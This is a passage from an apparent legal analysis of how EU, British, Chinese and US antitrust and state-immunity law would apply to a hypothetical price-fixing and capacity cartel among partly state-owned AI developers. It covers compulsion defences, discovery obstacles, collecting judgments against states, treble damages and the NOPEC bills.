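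The airlines also pointed out that European consumers would pay more only if freight forwarders and shippers passed the surcharges on. According to the Court of Justice of the European Union's *Monthly Case Law Digest* (2026), the effect was still immediate, because passing on a cost is how markets normally work. An American court that requires an effect to flow "in a straight line" might well have disagreed.

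A's sales to customers in Paris would satisfy the implementation test, wherever its data centre is. If A applied the capacity cap at a data centre serving only Asia, the Commission would have to rely on the qualified effects test and explain why a shortage there was likely to raise European prices, but it would not need the figures an American plaintiff would need. The Commission could also fine a licensee that sold nothing in Europe. Air Canada was liable even for routes within Europe that it was not allowed to fly, because it knew what the other airlines were doing and meant to contribute to their common aims.

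### When a law requires the cartel

C would again argue that its government ordered it to limit output. The European version of this defence comes from *Commission and France v Ladbroke Racing* (1997), in which a British bookmaker complained about the exclusive rights that French law gave to one horse-racing betting group. The Court held that the competition rules cover only what companies do on their own initiative. If a law requires the conduct or makes competition impossible, the companies are not responsible for the restriction.

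EU members also have a duty not to pass laws that defeat the competition rules. The Court of Justice explained what happens when they do in *Consorzio Industrie Fiammiferi* (2003), known as *CIF*. In 1923 Italy had created a consortium that match manufacturers had to join, and given it the exclusive right to make and sell matches in the country. A ministry set the price, and a committee divided production among the members. After a German match maker complained that it was struggling to sell in Italy, the Italian competition authority declared the legislation contrary to European law and found that the manufacturers had broken the competition rules.

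The Court agreed that a national authority must disapply such a law, meaning that it must treat the law as having no effect. The consequences for the companies depend on what the law required and when they acted:

- For past conduct that the law required, the authority may not punish them.
- Once its decision is final, it may punish them if they continue.
- If the law only encouraged or facilitated the conduct, it may punish them for the past too, but should take the law into account when it sets the penalty.

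Temple Lang (2004) explains that companies have no duty to disobey a law before someone has held it contrary to European law. They are also protected from claims by "other economic operators", so customers could not collect damages for a period when the law left the companies no choice.

The match makers had more choice than they claimed. They could still compete in ways other than price, and the law did not specify how to divide production. Manufacturers held four of the committee's five seats and could outvote the chairman, the only member with a duty to the public. They also traded quotas among themselves, which the law did not provide for. The Court left the final decision to the Italian court but plainly doubted that the state had imposed all of these restrictions. A national AI board on which developers divided up computing capacity would raise the same doubt.

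SAS, the Scandinavian airline, argued for a more generous rule for countries outside the EU, under which it would be enough that the country regulated or encouraged the coordination. The Court of Justice of the European Union rejected this, holding that the same rule applies to the laws of all countries and that companies must prove the law obliged them to act as they did. SAS succeeded on routes from Thailand, where the aviation department had set the surcharge itself, but Macfarlanes reports that it failed on routes from places such as Hong Kong, Japan, India and Singapore.

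C's defence therefore fails for the price floor and may succeed for the cap, as in the United States. A rule that made developers agree on a floor while letting them choose its level might excuse them in New York, but probably not in Europe. A foreign regulator's support would also help C less in Europe. In SAS's case in 2022, the General Court found no rule of international law that obliges the Commission to take account of a foreign competition authority's assessment.

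If C comes from an EU country and that country's quota breaches EU law, an authority could disapply the quota, and C would lose its protection from then on. Governments outside the EU have no duty under the EU treaties to avoid such laws, so if C comes from elsewhere, its defence for the cap would seem to last as long as the quota. A non-EU quota could therefore protect a company for longer than an EU one, which is odd, and the Court may one day have to reconsider this.

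### Two companies with the same owner

An agreement violates Article 101 only if it is between at least two undertakings. In *Viho v Commission* (1996), the pen maker Parker told its wholly owned subsidiaries not to sell outside their own countries. The Court held that Article 101 did not apply, because the subsidiaries followed their parent's instructions and formed a single economic unit with it. The US Supreme Court adopted a similar rule for a parent and its wholly owned subsidiary in *Copperweld* (1984). If the same state owned both A and B, they could argue that they too were a single economic unit and that Article 101 did not apply to a deal between them.

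They would cite the European Commission's *Case M.7850* (2016), on a plan by the French company EDF and China General Nuclear Power Corporation (CGN) to build nuclear power stations in Britain. The companies needed the Commission's approval only if each had an EU turnover above €250 million. CGN's own turnover was too low. But SASAC, the Chinese commission for state assets, owned 90% of CGN, so the European Commission had to decide whether to add the turnover of SASAC's other companies.

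The Commission asked whether CGN had the power to decide its strategy, business plan and budget independently of the state, and whether the state could coordinate it with other companies. CGN replied that Chinese law barred the government from intervening in the legitimate business of its companies. It added that it shared no directors with SASAC and that its confidentiality rules prevented it from giving secrets to other state companies.

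The Commission disagreed, concluding that SASAC's companies in the energy industry were not independent of SASAC. SASAC appointed and rewarded senior managers, received annual investment plans and took part in major decisions. CGN had also joined an alliance of Chinese nuclear companies that, according to an industry association, the government had directed in order to end "detrimental or unseemly competition in export markets". With the companies' turnover added, the deal needed the Commission's approval, which it gave. The Commission did not decide whether companies owned by local governments belonged to the same unit.

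Earlier decisions had left the question open, as Mondaq's *Transactions with Chinese state owned companies more likely to trigger merger filing* explains. Michelle Price reported at the time that the Commission had never before publicly said that all state companies in a sector should count as one.

Adrian Emch, a competition lawyer in Beijing, argued in Wolters Kluwer's *EU merger control complications for Chinese SOE transactions* that if Chinese state companies are one unit, then agreements between them may fall outside EU competition law, and so may their mergers with each other. Consistency supports his argument, because the Commission should not be able to treat two companies as one when reviewing a merger and as two when punishing a cartel.

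The Commission can answer that the two questions are different. In a merger case, it asks what the state has the power to do because it is predicting the future, whereas in a cartel case it can look at what happened. If A and B bargained over the price floor and checked on each other afterwards, their owner was probably not telling both of them what to charge. That answer seems right to me as a matter of evidence, but it would fail if documents showed that one ministry had set both companies' prices before they met.

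The argument would not help A and B much in this cartel anyway. C and D do not belong to A and B's state, so the agreement would still be between three undertakings, with A and B counted as one. The argument would matter only if A and B had made a separate deal between themselves.

Being treated as part of a larger state group could also increase the developers' fines. Suppose A sells $500 million a year to European customers and the cartel lasts two years. Under its guidelines, the Commission might take 16% of those sales for each year and add another 16% as a deterrent, for a fine of $240 million. But it may not fine an undertaking more than 10% of its worldwide turnover. If A's turnover is $2 billion, the limit is $200 million. If A is part of a state group with a turnover of $50 billion, the limit is $5 billion, so the group pays the full $240 million.

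The Commission can also hold a parent company liable for its subsidiary's cartel. In *Akzo Nobel* (2009), the Court allowed the Commission to presume that a parent that owns all of a subsidiary's shares decisively influences what the subsidiary does. If B's holding company owns all of B, it would have to rebut that presumption to avoid liability. In the United States, the customers would need much more evidence to hold a parent company liable.

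### Britain

The cartel ban in Britain's Competition Act 1998 is modelled on Article 101. It used to cover only agreements that companies implemented, or intended to implement, in the United Kingdom. The Digital Markets, Competition and Consumers Act 2024 extended it, from January 1, 2025, to agreements likely to have an immediate, substantial and foreseeable effect on trade within the United Kingdom. This is essentially the qualified effects test, and it gives the British regulator, the Competition and Markets Authority (CMA), a better chance of reaching the capacity cap.

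British courts were already fairly open to foreign cartel claims. In *Iiyama v Samsung* (2018), a group that sold computer monitors sued over components that manufacturers had first bought in Asia. The Court of Appeal let the claims go to trial because the cartels might have had qualified effects in Europe, although Motorola had lost in Chicago on rather similar facts.

Under section 3 of the State Immunity Act 1978, a foreign state has no immunity in proceedings about a commercial transaction it has entered into. The term covers contracts to supply goods or services, loans, and any other transaction or activity in which the state engages "otherwise than in the exercise of sovereign authority". A promise to competitors is neither a supply contract nor a loan, so customers who sued A's government would have to rely on the last category.

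A and B would come under section 14 instead. It covers a "separate entity", meaning one that is distinct from the government's executive organs and can sue or be sued. Such an entity is immune only if the case is about something it did in the exercise of sovereign authority and a state would have been immune in the same circumstances. A would therefore have to establish its immunity, whereas under the FSIA it is immune unless the customers show otherwise. Section 14 applies to B in the same way, despite the extra company between B and its government.

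*Kuwait Airways v Iraqi Airways* (1995) is the best illustration. When Iraq invaded Kuwait in 1990, its state airline, Iraqi Airways, flew ten of Kuwait Airways' aircraft to Iraq on the government's orders. Iraq then dissolved Kuwait Airways by decree and gave the aircraft to Iraqi Airways. The House of Lords, then Britain's highest court, held that Iraqi Airways was immune for helping to seize the aircraft but not for treating them as its own after the decree. Lord Goff explained that acting on a state's instructions is not enough for immunity, because a state can instruct a company to do something that any private person could do.

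On that reasoning, A has little chance of immunity for the price floor, even if a minister approved it. C might claim immunity for its quota under section 14, since the section does not mention ownership, but obeying a quota is not an act of government either. C would do better with the compulsion defence. The Competition Act's own exclusion for legal requirements concerns British legislation, so C would have to rely on European case law from before Brexit, which British courts generally still follow.

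English courts have their own act of state rule, which the Supreme Court restated in 2021 in a dispute over Venezuela's gold reserves. The customers can avoid the rule as they would in New York, by challenging the agreement and accepting the quota as valid.

The Competition and Markets Authority (CMA) may find it easier to act against a state-owned company than private customers, who must sue in court. The State Immunity Act 1978 provides immunity from the jurisdiction of British courts, but the CMA imposes fines by administrative decision. No court appears to have decided whether a state-owned company could use the Act to resist such a fine.

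### China

China's Anti-Monopoly Law, in effect since 2008 and revised in 2022, forbids competitors to fix prices, limit output or divide markets. It also forbids them to restrict the development of new technology or products, which would cover an agreement to delay AI models. The law applies to conduct abroad that restricts competition in China.

State-owned companies are not exempt, but Article 8 gives some of them special treatment. In industries that the state controls and that are vital to the economy or national security, the state protects companies' lawful business and regulates their conduct and prices. The article also forbids these companies to use their position to harm consumers. It can be read as requiring them to follow the law like any other company, or as leaving their supervision to the government rather than the competition regulator. The word "lawful" favours the first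 reading, since a price-fixing agreement is not lawful business.

China's enforcement against state-controlled firms has been mixed. In 2011 regulators investigated China Telecom and China Unicom over what they charged competitors for broadband access. The two companies promised to improve, and no fine followed. In 2013 provincial authorities fined the state-controlled liquor makers Moutai and Wuliangye a total of 449 million yuan for controlling their distributors' prices. In the most relevant case, in 2014, regulators punished a cartel of car insurers in Zhejiang province. PICC, a state-controlled insurer, avoided a fine by confessing first, and China Life, also state-controlled, received a large reduction. The regulators evidently did not think common state control made the insurers a single company.

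China's Anti-Monopoly Law exempts agreements that protect the country's legitimate interests in foreign trade. Most of the other exemptions also require companies to show that consumers share the benefit, but this one does not. A Chinese developer could try to use it for a cartel that raised prices only abroad.

A Chinese official's order would help C less than a European law would. Chinese law bars officials from forcing companies into monopoly agreements, but companies that comply remain liable. Under the regulator's 2023 rules, proof of this coercion can only reduce the penalty.

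Foreign states had absolute immunity in Chinese courts until January 1, 2024, when the Foreign State Immunity Law took effect. They now have no immunity for commercial activities that take place in China or have a direct effect there. Two provisions would help A's government more than the FSIA does. Chinese judges must consider the purpose of an act as well as its nature, so A's government could argue that its AI developer exists for national security. The foreign ministry may also give the court its opinion when a case affects major national interests. China may reduce another country's immunity if that country gives China less immunity than the law provides.

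A company counts as a foreign state under this law only if the state has authorised it to exercise sovereign power and it is acting on that authority. Selling subscriptions does not qualify, so A and B would have no immunity for the price floor if they came from outside China. In March 2025 the Supreme People's Court issued a notice to lower courts on procedure in these cases, but few rulings show how judges will apply the law.

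A Chinese investigation of foreign developers could become part of a larger dispute. In September 2025, during trade talks between China and the United States, the Chinese regulator announced a preliminary finding that the American chip maker Nvidia had violated the Anti-Monopoly Law. Several leading American developers have also kept their models out of mainland China, so D might have no Chinese customers to overcharge.

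### Where a regulator would face the fewest obstacles

| Licensee | European Union | Britain | China |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | An undertaking when it sells subscriptions | Immune only for sovereign acts | No immunity for the floor if foreign; Article 8 may matter if Chinese |
| B | Same as A, and its holding company may share liability | Same as A | Same as A |
| C | Liable for the floor; protected for the cap only if its quota required it | Much the same, under older European case law | A Chinese order would only reduce the penalty; a foreign order is untested |

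The European Commission has the clearest path because it has already pursued a foreign state-controlled company, can reach conduct abroad based on probable effects alone, and can act even if a foreign government encouraged that conduct. The CMA applies nearly the same law to a smaller market but has tested it less. The Chinese regulator could be the quickest to act against A or B if they came from an unfriendly country, and the least likely to act if they were Chinese.

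The Commission's great weakness is that its cases take so long. The main appeals in the airfreight cartel case ended more than twenty years after an airline confessed in December 2005. The Commission had to start again in 2017 because its first decision was inconsistent about who had joined which part of the cartel. The Commission should therefore state from the start which licensees joined the floor and which joined the cap.

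European customers can use a Commission decision in their own lawsuits, because national courts in the EU may not contradict it. They can recover only their losses plus interest, not treble damages. But indirect purchasers can sue too. A French company that bought capacity through a reseller could recover any overcharge the reseller passed on.

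## Obtaining evidence and collecting a judgment

American customers who defeat every motion to dismiss must still prove that the four licensees made the agreement, and then collect any damages they win. State ownership can slow both steps. A's records are abroad, its government can forbid it to hand them over, and American law protects much of that government's property from seizure even after the customers win.

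### Documents held abroad

Discovery in an American lawsuit requires each side to give the other its relevant documents and let it question witnesses before trial. Once A has lost its immunity, it has to take part like any other defendant. But many countries consider American discovery intrusive, and some have blocking laws, which forbid sending evidence to a foreign court without official permission.

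The leading case on these laws, *Société Nationale Industrielle Aérospatiale v. U.S. District Court* (1987), involved two companies that the French state owned. One of their aircraft crashed in Iowa, and the injured people asked for documents. The companies replied that a French law of 1980 made it a crime to supply them except through the Hague Evidence Convention, a treaty under which a court asks another country's authorities to gather evidence. The Supreme Court held that the treaty was optional and that a blocking law does not stop an American judge from ordering a party to produce documents. But the judge should first weigh:

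- how important the documents are to the case;
- how specific the request is;
- whether the documents originated in the United States;
- whether the plaintiff could get the information another way;
- how much each country's interests would suffer if the other's prevailed.

The customers should therefore ask A for something narrow, such as its sales director's messages to the other licensees in the month of the meeting. A request for everything about A's computing capacity would cover military work and give A's government a good reason to object. They should start with D, which keeps its files in the United States and has copies of whatever the others sent it.

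D's files could prove the agreement, but they probably won't include C's letters to its ministry. If C is Chinese, the Data Security Law of 2021 bars it from giving a foreign court data stored in China unless the authorities approve. The ministry could also declare the letters state secrets. C would then be asking the judge to believe that its government had ordered the conduct, but would be withholding the best evidence of the order. Because C has to prove compulsion, the judge could reasonably reject the defence.

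The licensing body's records may be unavailable too. The International Organizations Immunities Act makes a designated organisation's archives inviolable, so the customers should ask each licensee for its own copies of the reports it filed.

### Defendants that refuse

In the 1970s, governments used blocking laws to protect a uranium cartel. Westinghouse, an American company that had promised to supply power stations with uranium, accused 29 producers of fixing the price. Canada and Australia, whose governments had supported the cartel, made it illegal to release documents about it. Nine foreign producers never appeared in court, and the trial judge entered default judgments against them. In 1980 an appeals court agreed that the judge could proceed, despite objections from several governments.

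A judge can respond more mildly to a defendant that appears but withholds evidence, by treating a disputed fact as proved, excluding a defence or imposing a fine. In *Société Internationale v. Rogers* (1958), a case about Swiss bank secrecy, the Supreme Court held that a judge should not dismiss the claim of a party that had tried in good faith to get permission to produce its records. The missing records might still weaken that party's case at trial. C should therefore apply to its ministry for permission and keep the reply.

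Fines are harder to use against a state. The Federal Judicial Center, the research agency of the federal courts, calls the power to sanction foreign states "open to debate" in its guide for judges (2018). The Fifth Circuit held in 2006 that a court could not order the Republic of Congo to pay money into court for contempt, and the US government has argued that the FSIA does not permit courts to enforce such fines. But in 2019 the D.C. Circuit upheld a fine of $50,000 a day against an unnamed state-owned company that had ignored a grand jury's subpoena, and left for later how to collect it.

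The customers would do better to ask for a penalty that doesn't require collecting money. If A hides its travel records, for example, the judge could treat it as proved that A's sales director attended the meeting. This finding would not prove that D attended, so the customers would still need evidence against D.

### Defendants that never appear

A might ignore the case. Under the U.S. Code's *Extent of liability* and the sections that follow it, a plaintiff cannot win by default against a foreign state or its instrumentality without "evidence satisfactory to the court". Missouri's antitrust case against China over masks and other protective equipment shows that a court may apply this requirement lightly.

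None of the nine Chinese defendants appeared. Judge Limbaugh treated the state's evidence as uncontroverted and found all nine liable for monopolisation (U.S. District Court for the Eastern District of Missouri, *Memorandum and Judgment*, 2025). He accepted an economist's estimate that hoarding had cost Missouri $8.04 billion in tax revenue, including projected losses through 2051, and added $123 million that the state had overpaid for equipment. Trebling brought the total to $24.5 billion. He also held that foreign states are "persons" under antitrust law, although the trial judge in the machinists' suit against OPEC had held the opposite.

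Transnational Litigation Blog's *The $24 Billion Judgment Against China in Missouri's COVID Suit* criticises the judge for treating nine defendants as one and for not explaining how he separated the effect of hoarding from everything else that spread the disease. These are serious faults because the evidence requirement exists to protect a defendant that isn't there to object.

Mississippi won a similar default judgment of more than $25 billion in November 2025. The state had dropped one defendant, the Chinese Academy of Sciences, after the academy hired a lawyer, according to Transnational Litigation Blog's *New Developments in U.S. Covid Litigation Against China* (2025). In the *Memorandum Opinion and Judgment* (2025) of the U.S. District Court for the Southern District of Mississippi, Judge McNeel wrote that he had to accept the state's factual allegations as true, apart from the amount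 of damages. That rule is hard to reconcile with the statute, although he did hold a hearing on the evidence.

If A does not appear in court, the customers should still prove their case in full, with the price lists, the invoices and an economist who will answer the judge's questions, because an absent defendant can return years later to attack the judgment. In 2026 Hubei province, one of the nine defendants in Missouri's case, hired an American law firm to fight the judgment (Wong 2026, *China Hires Top U.S. Law Firm*).

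### Immunity from seizure

Even when a foreign state has lost its immunity from suit, section 1609 of the FSIA protects its property from seizure, subject to the exceptions in section 1610. This immunity for property is broader than the immunity from suit, so a plaintiff can win a judgment and find no property that can be seized to pay it.

The U.S. Code's *Exceptions to the immunity from attachment or execution* sets different rules for a state and its instrumentality. If the customers won against A's government, they could usually take only property in the United States that the government used for commerce there and had also used for the activity behind the claim. A government's farmland or shares in other companies would almost never qualify. If the customers won against A under the commercial activity exception, and A did business in the United States, they could take any of A's property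 there, whatever A used it for.

Section 1611 protects some property, such as a foreign central bank's own funds and property of a military character, even when an exception would otherwise apply. Diplomatic treaties protect embassies and their bank accounts.

| Property | Could the customers take it to collect from A? |
|---|---|
| A's bank account in New York | Yes |
| A's shares in its Delaware subsidiary | Yes |
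| Subscription fees that American customers owe A | Probably |
| A's data centre at home | Not through an American court |
| A refinery in Texas belonging to another company of the same state | No, unless a court disregards the separation between them |
| Its government's central bank reserves in New York | No |

The subscription fees could be the most useful item. The Ninth Circuit held that a French company's debt to Iran was not property in the United States, because under California law a debt is located where the debtor is. By the same reasoning, money that an American business owes A is in the United States, and a court could order the business to pay the customers instead.

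However, the customers cannot freeze A's property before judgment to secure payment unless A has explicitly agreed to allow it, so A could move its cash home during the lawsuit. After judgment, they must wait a "reasonable period" before seizing anything. If A has defaulted, that period starts only once they have sent A the judgment. Missouri's attorney general announced in November 2025 that the waiting period was over, but she was only then asking the State Department to deliver the judgment.

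The Supreme Court gave creditors some help in finding a state's property when it held in *Republic of Argentina v. NML Capital* (2014) that the FSIA does not stop a court from ordering disclosure of the state's assets anywhere in the world. Foreign courts decide whether to seize assets in their own countries, and many dislike treble damages. Britain's Protection of Trading Interests Act 1980, which Parliament passed partly because of the uranium case, forbids British courts to enforce a judgment for multiplied damages. It also lets a British company that has paid such a judgment sue to recover the amount above the plaintiff's loss.

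If B and C are not instrumentalities, their property has no special protection. The customers could use ordinary collection rules against them, but would still need to find property to seize.

### Crystallex and the sale of Citgo's parent

The mining company Crystallex has spent years trying to collect a debt from Venezuela, even though valuable Venezuelan property was easy to find in the United States. Its claim arose when Venezuela cancelled the company's contract to develop a gold deposit. Crystallex tried to collect from the shares that PDVSA, the state oil company, held in Citgo's American parent.

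| Date | What happened |
|---|---|
| February 2011 | Venezuela cancels the contract |
| April 2016 | Arbitrators award Crystallex $1.2 billion plus interest |
| March 2017 | A federal court in Washington confirms the award |
| August 2018 | A Delaware judge lets Crystallex attach the shares |
| July 2019 | The Third Circuit upholds that ruling |
| October 2022 | The judge sets the rules for an auction |
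| November 2025 | He approves a sale for about $5.9 billion |
| October 2026 | The Third Circuit hears an appeal against the sale |

Venezuela owed the debt but PDVSA owned the shares, so Crystallex first had to prove that PDVSA was the government's alter ego. It succeeded, and other creditors then added claims far larger than the sale price. Because of US sanctions on Venezuela, the buyer also needed a Treasury licence.

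The winning bidder was Amber Energy, an affiliate of the investment firm Elliott. Blum (2026), in *Paul Singer’s Elliott positioned to win Venezuela’s forced sale of Citgo Petroleum*, described it as poised to close the deal in January 2026, just after the United States removed Venezuela's president, Nicolás Maduro. But the appeal continued, and Crystallex asked the court to make Venezuela's lawyers prove that they still represented the country under its new leader (Law360's *Crystallex Warns Of Delay Tactic In Citgo Sale Appeal*). At the October hearing, the judges seemed to doubt the argument that an appearance of bias had tainted the sale (Law360's *3rd Circ. Questions Claims Of Bias In $6B Citgo Sale*). Gold Reserve, another mining company, then asked the Delaware court to cancel the sale and reopen the bidding, citing a bid of $12.13 billion (Mann (2026), in *Miner Asks US Court to Reopen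 Citgo Auction*).

The customers would have an advantage over Crystallex because their judgment would be against A itself. They could take A's shares in its Delaware subsidiary without proving that A and its government were the same entity. However, they might find less to sell. Unlike a refinery, which cannot be moved out of the country, an AI developer's American subsidiary may consist of an office, some sales staff and a contract with its parent.

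### Can a state owe treble damages?

Like D, A would owe treble damages, because the FSIA's ban on punitive damages, in section 1606, does not cover instrumentalities. It is harder to say whether A's government would owe them too if the customers had also won against it. Judge Limbaugh trebled Missouri's damages without discussing section 1606, and the Supreme Court does not appear to have decided the question.

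The government could quote *Texas Industries v. Radcliff Materials* (1981), where the Court wrote that trebling "reveals an intent to punish past, and to deter future, unlawful conduct". The customers could answer with *Brunswick v. Pueblo Bowl-O-Mat* (1977), where the Court called treble damages primarily a remedy, because only injured people receive them and the amount depends on the injury. Trebling also makes up for losses that antitrust law otherwise ignores, such as most prejudgment interest.

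In *Pfizer v. India* (1978), the U.S. Supreme Court let India sue American drug makers for treble damages. Congress then passed *Public Law 97-393* (1982), which limits most foreign states to their actual losses when they sue. A's government could argue that a state that cannot collect treble damages should not have to pay them. The customers would reply that Congress could have protected foreign states as defendants in the same statute and did not.

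The government probably has the better argument, because two thirds of a trebled award is in addition to the plaintiff's proved loss. If that argument succeeds, the government would owe $600 million on a year's overcharge, while A would owe $1.8 billion.

### Why Licensee D could pay for everyone

Since each defendant is liable for the whole sum, the customers will try to get from D whatever they cannot get from A, B and C. D is the easiest to collect from, because it has offices, bank accounts and data centres in the United States.

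Under US antitrust law, D cannot make the others repay it. When a customer sued Texas Industries, a concrete seller, for price fixing, the company asked the court to make three alleged co-conspirators contribute to any damages. The Supreme Court unanimously refused, because Congress had not created a right of contribution and judges had no authority to create one. The Court recognised that this might be unfair between wrongdoers but left the matter to Congress. European law lets a cartel member recover a share from the others, although D would still have to collect it from them.

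Suppose D made $2 billion of the $6 billion in American sales, and the cartel lasted one year. Courts subtract settlements after trebling damages, so a small settlement by one defendant leaves the other defendants liable for most of the trebled amount.

| What happens | What D pays |
|---|---|
| All four pay according to their American sales, which the law does not require | $600 million |
| A, B and C settle for $50 million each, and D loses at trial | $1.65 billion |
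| The customers collect nothing from A, B or C | $1.8 billion |
| D confesses first and qualifies for leniency | $200 million |

The last row depends on a 2004 statute, the Antitrust Criminal Penalty Enhancement and Reform Act. A company that confesses to the Justice Department under its leniency programme, and then helps the customers, owes only the actual loss on its own sales. Plaintiffs usually benefit, because they get an insider's evidence and can collect the rest from the other members. Here they could end up worse off, because if A, B and C had no property within reach, the customers would have D's documents but only $200 million to cover a loss of $600 million.

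The rules also encourage the other defendants to settle early. A might offer the customers a small payment and its internal messages. If a blocking law would otherwise keep the messages secret, they could be worth more to the customers than the money. D would then face stronger evidence and still be liable for nearly the same amount. Defendants sometimes protect themselves with a judgment-sharing agreement, in which each promises to pay a fixed share if they lose. But A has little reason to sign one if it expects to pay nothing.

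An American developer therefore has more reason to fear joining this cartel than a purely private cartel. In the worst case, D pays nine times the $200 million that its own American customers overpaid. It could ask A's government to promise in advance to cover any damages, but the promise would be strong evidence of a conspiracy, and an American court would be unlikely to enforce it. A and B have much less to lose, but they need D because an American rival outside the cartel could undercut its price floor. D's exposure to damages may therefore be the customers' best protection.

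### Injunctions, charges and exclusion

The customers can also ask for an order forbidding the licensees to coordinate prices. D would obey it or face contempt proceedings, but A might ignore it, and the only practical penalty might be a fine that nobody could collect. Mississippi obtained an injunction against China as well as damages, and it is hard to see how a court would enforce the injunction.

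Criminal charges can put pressure on A's managers, whatever immunity the company claims. In 2014 Germany extradited an Italian executive to the United States over a cartel in marine hose, which tankers use to load oil. Countries often refuse to extradite their own citizens, but an indicted manager who travels abroad could be extradited from another country. A manager who acted on a government official's orders might claim his own immunity.

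Exclusion from the American market would hurt a company that depends on it, but the usual tool, an import ban by the International Trade Commission, does not fit AI. The commission can block imports of "articles" that compete unfairly, but in *ClearCorrect v. ITC* (2015) a federal appeals court held that the word covers only physical things, so the commission couldn't stop A's answers from arriving over the network. The Commerce Department can ban foreign software on national security grounds, as it did with the Russian company Kaspersky's products in 2024, but it would need a security reason to ban A. Banning A would also remove a seller from a market that already had too little competition.

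### Retaliation

A judgment against a state can prompt a countersuit. The Wuhan city government, the Wuhan Institute of Virology and the Chinese Academy of Sciences sued Missouri in a Wuhan court on April 30, 2025, less than two months after the American judgment (Transnational Litigation Blog's *China’s Covid Countersuit*). They accuse Missouri and its attorneys general of defamation and abusive litigation. The Straits Times' *Chinese court hears COVID defamation case against US state of Missouri* (2026) reports that the court formally accepted the case in November 2026 and that the plaintiffs want an apology and 356 billion yuan (about $53 billion). That sum is more than twice what Missouri won.

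The Salina Post (2025) reports that experts in international law thought the countersuit made Missouri even less likely to collect and could expose American assets abroad. The blogger Ted Folkman asked how Americans would feel in China's position. In 2021 people accused the United States and other Western countries of hoarding vaccines, and few Americans would have wanted a foreign court to award damages for that.

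His comparison is weaker for a price floor, which no government needed to protect its people. But A's government could still retaliate, and the AI customers are easier targets than Missouri. A bank with branches in A's home country might lose its licence there or face an investigation. Some of the largest customers may therefore prefer to stay out of the lawsuit, and companies with no business in A's country should lead it.

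## Changing the outcome by statute, licence or treaty

Most of the obstacles the customers face come from rules that could be rewritten before a cartel forms. Congress could change the law on suing foreign states. The drafters of the licensing regime could also require promises from developers or their governments as a condition of a licence.

### The NOPEC bills

Congress could model a statute on the No Oil Producing and Exporting Cartels Act (NOPEC), a bill that would let the US government sue OPEC's member states and their companies. Lawmakers have discussed versions of it since 2000, according to Fortune's *Congress Is Again Pushing a Bill That Lets the U.S. Sue OPEC* (2018). Two Republicans and two Democrats introduced the most recent Senate version, the U.S. Senate's *No Oil Producing and Exporting Cartels Act of 2023* (2023).

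The bill's first operative part makes it an offence for a foreign state, or its instrumentality or agent, to act with anyone else to limit the production of oil or gas, set the price, or otherwise restrain trade in it. By naming foreign states, the bill would settle whether antitrust law binds them, a question on which the trial judges in the OPEC and Missouri cases disagreed. The conduct must have a "direct, substantial, and reasonably foreseeable effect" in the United States. That phrase comes from the FTAIA, so courts would probably keep disagreeing about what "direct" means. The bill also requires such an effect for sales made straight to Americans, though the FTAIA does not.

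The next part deals with defences. No court could refuse to decide the merits because of the act of state, foreign sovereign compulsion or political question doctrines. This would remove the grounds on which the appeals courts dismissed the OPEC suits, but the drafting has gaps:

- Comity is not on the list, and comity is how the Chinese vitamin C exporters finally won.
- A company that proves compulsion wants the court to decide the merits, in its favour. The drafters probably meant to abolish that defence, but the text only stops a court from declining to rule.
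- Part of the political question doctrine comes from the Constitution, so Congress may be unable to remove it.

The 2007 version from the U.S. House of Representatives was narrower, removing sovereign immunity and the act of state doctrine.

The bill also adds two exceptions to the FSIA, one to immunity from suit for any case under the new offence and one to the immunity that protects property from seizure. The second exception has limited reach because the FSIA has one list of exceptions for a state's property and a broader list for an instrumentality's, and the bill changes only the first. If an AI version of the bill used the same wording, the government could seize property that Licensee A used for business in the United States. To seize anything else A owned there, the government would still have to fit the case within the commercial activity exception.

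Finally, only the Attorney General could sue under NOPEC. If Congress copied it word for word in a law on AI, the customers could not use that law to recover any of their $600 million. They could still bring ordinary claims under Section 1, but the defendants would keep every defence to those claims.

### Why NOPEC has not passed

NOPEC came closest to becoming law in 2007, when the House approved one version by 345 votes to 72 and the Senate another by 70 to 23. The two chambers never reconciled them, as the National Law Review explains. President Bush threatened a veto, and President Obama later did the same.

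The House Judiciary Committee approved the bill again in 2021, by voice vote. The Senate Judiciary Committee approved it on May 5, 2022, by 17 votes to 4. Winston & Strawn's *Anti-OPEC Legislation Advances in Senate* describes that text as short and simple but potentially far-reaching. The White House warned of unintended consequences. The bill reached the Senate calendar in October and died there, according to LegiScan's *US SB977*. The 2023 House version did not get past committee, as Congress Docket's *H.R. 3081 NOPEC* shows.

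Nobody appears to have revived the bill in the Congress that began in January 2025. GovInfo's *Antitrust Policy*, a subject index to the Congressional Record, listed the Senate bill in 2023 but lists no successor for 2025 or for 2026 through May 19.

The Trump administration has tried diplomatic pressure instead. It encouraged Venezuela and Iraq to consider leaving OPEC in 2026 and stopped Venezuela from paying its membership dues, according to Ya Libnan's *US pushed Venezuela and Iraq to leave OPEC* (2026). Saudi Arabia's crown prince then persuaded the administration not to press Venezuela further. Diplomatic pressure needs no exception to immunity, but a president can drop it for reasons unrelated to the cartel's effect on buyers.

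Opponents of NOPEC predict, among other things, that other countries would retaliate by letting people sue American government bodies. China's immunity law already provides for such retaliation. Supporters can answer that a foreign copy of NOPEC would threaten only American bodies that joined a cartel, but a foreign government could pass a broader law. The United States now owns parts of several companies, including 5% of Licensee D in the example, so it has more to lose than it did in 2007.

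Another prediction is that the bill would disrupt oil markets. OPEC's secretary general told members that it could make oil prices more volatile and lead to the seizure of their assets, Hart Energy reported. The energy minister of the United Arab Emirates warned that prices could rise by as much as 300%, according to The Washington Times (2022). These warnings are partly threats, since the exporters would decide how much oil to withhold. But American producers opposed the bill too. BOE Report's *US oil trade group opposes bill allowing lawsuits against OPEC* (2022) describes a letter in which the American Petroleum Institute argued that more domestic production was the better answer. In *No Oil Producing and Exporting Cartels Act (NOPEC)*, the advocacy group SAFE predicts the opposite, that enforcement would reduce sudden price swings.

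The U.S. Chamber of Commerce (2022) objected that plaintiffs can already sue over states' commercial activity, and that the bill would stop courts from weighing immunity claims carefully. The first point is correct, but no plaintiff has yet won a case against OPEC under existing law.

The diplomatic objection is the hardest to answer. Axios' *NOPEC bill risks volatile oil prices and blowback from U.S. allies* (2019) listed new risks to foreign relations among the bill's likely effects. NOPEC addresses this by leaving every decision to sue to the Attorney General, who works for the President. One supporter told reporters that the United States needed "sticks as well as carrots" with Saudi Arabia. On this view, the law would be useful even if the government never filed a case, though the threat of a suit would lose its force if no president carried it out.

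These objections are weaker for AI in one respect. The United States has its own leading developers, so a foreign government that cut off access to its models would do less damage than the Arab oil embargo did in 1973. But the risk of retaliation against American companies abroad is about the same.

### *CIMEX* and implied abrogation

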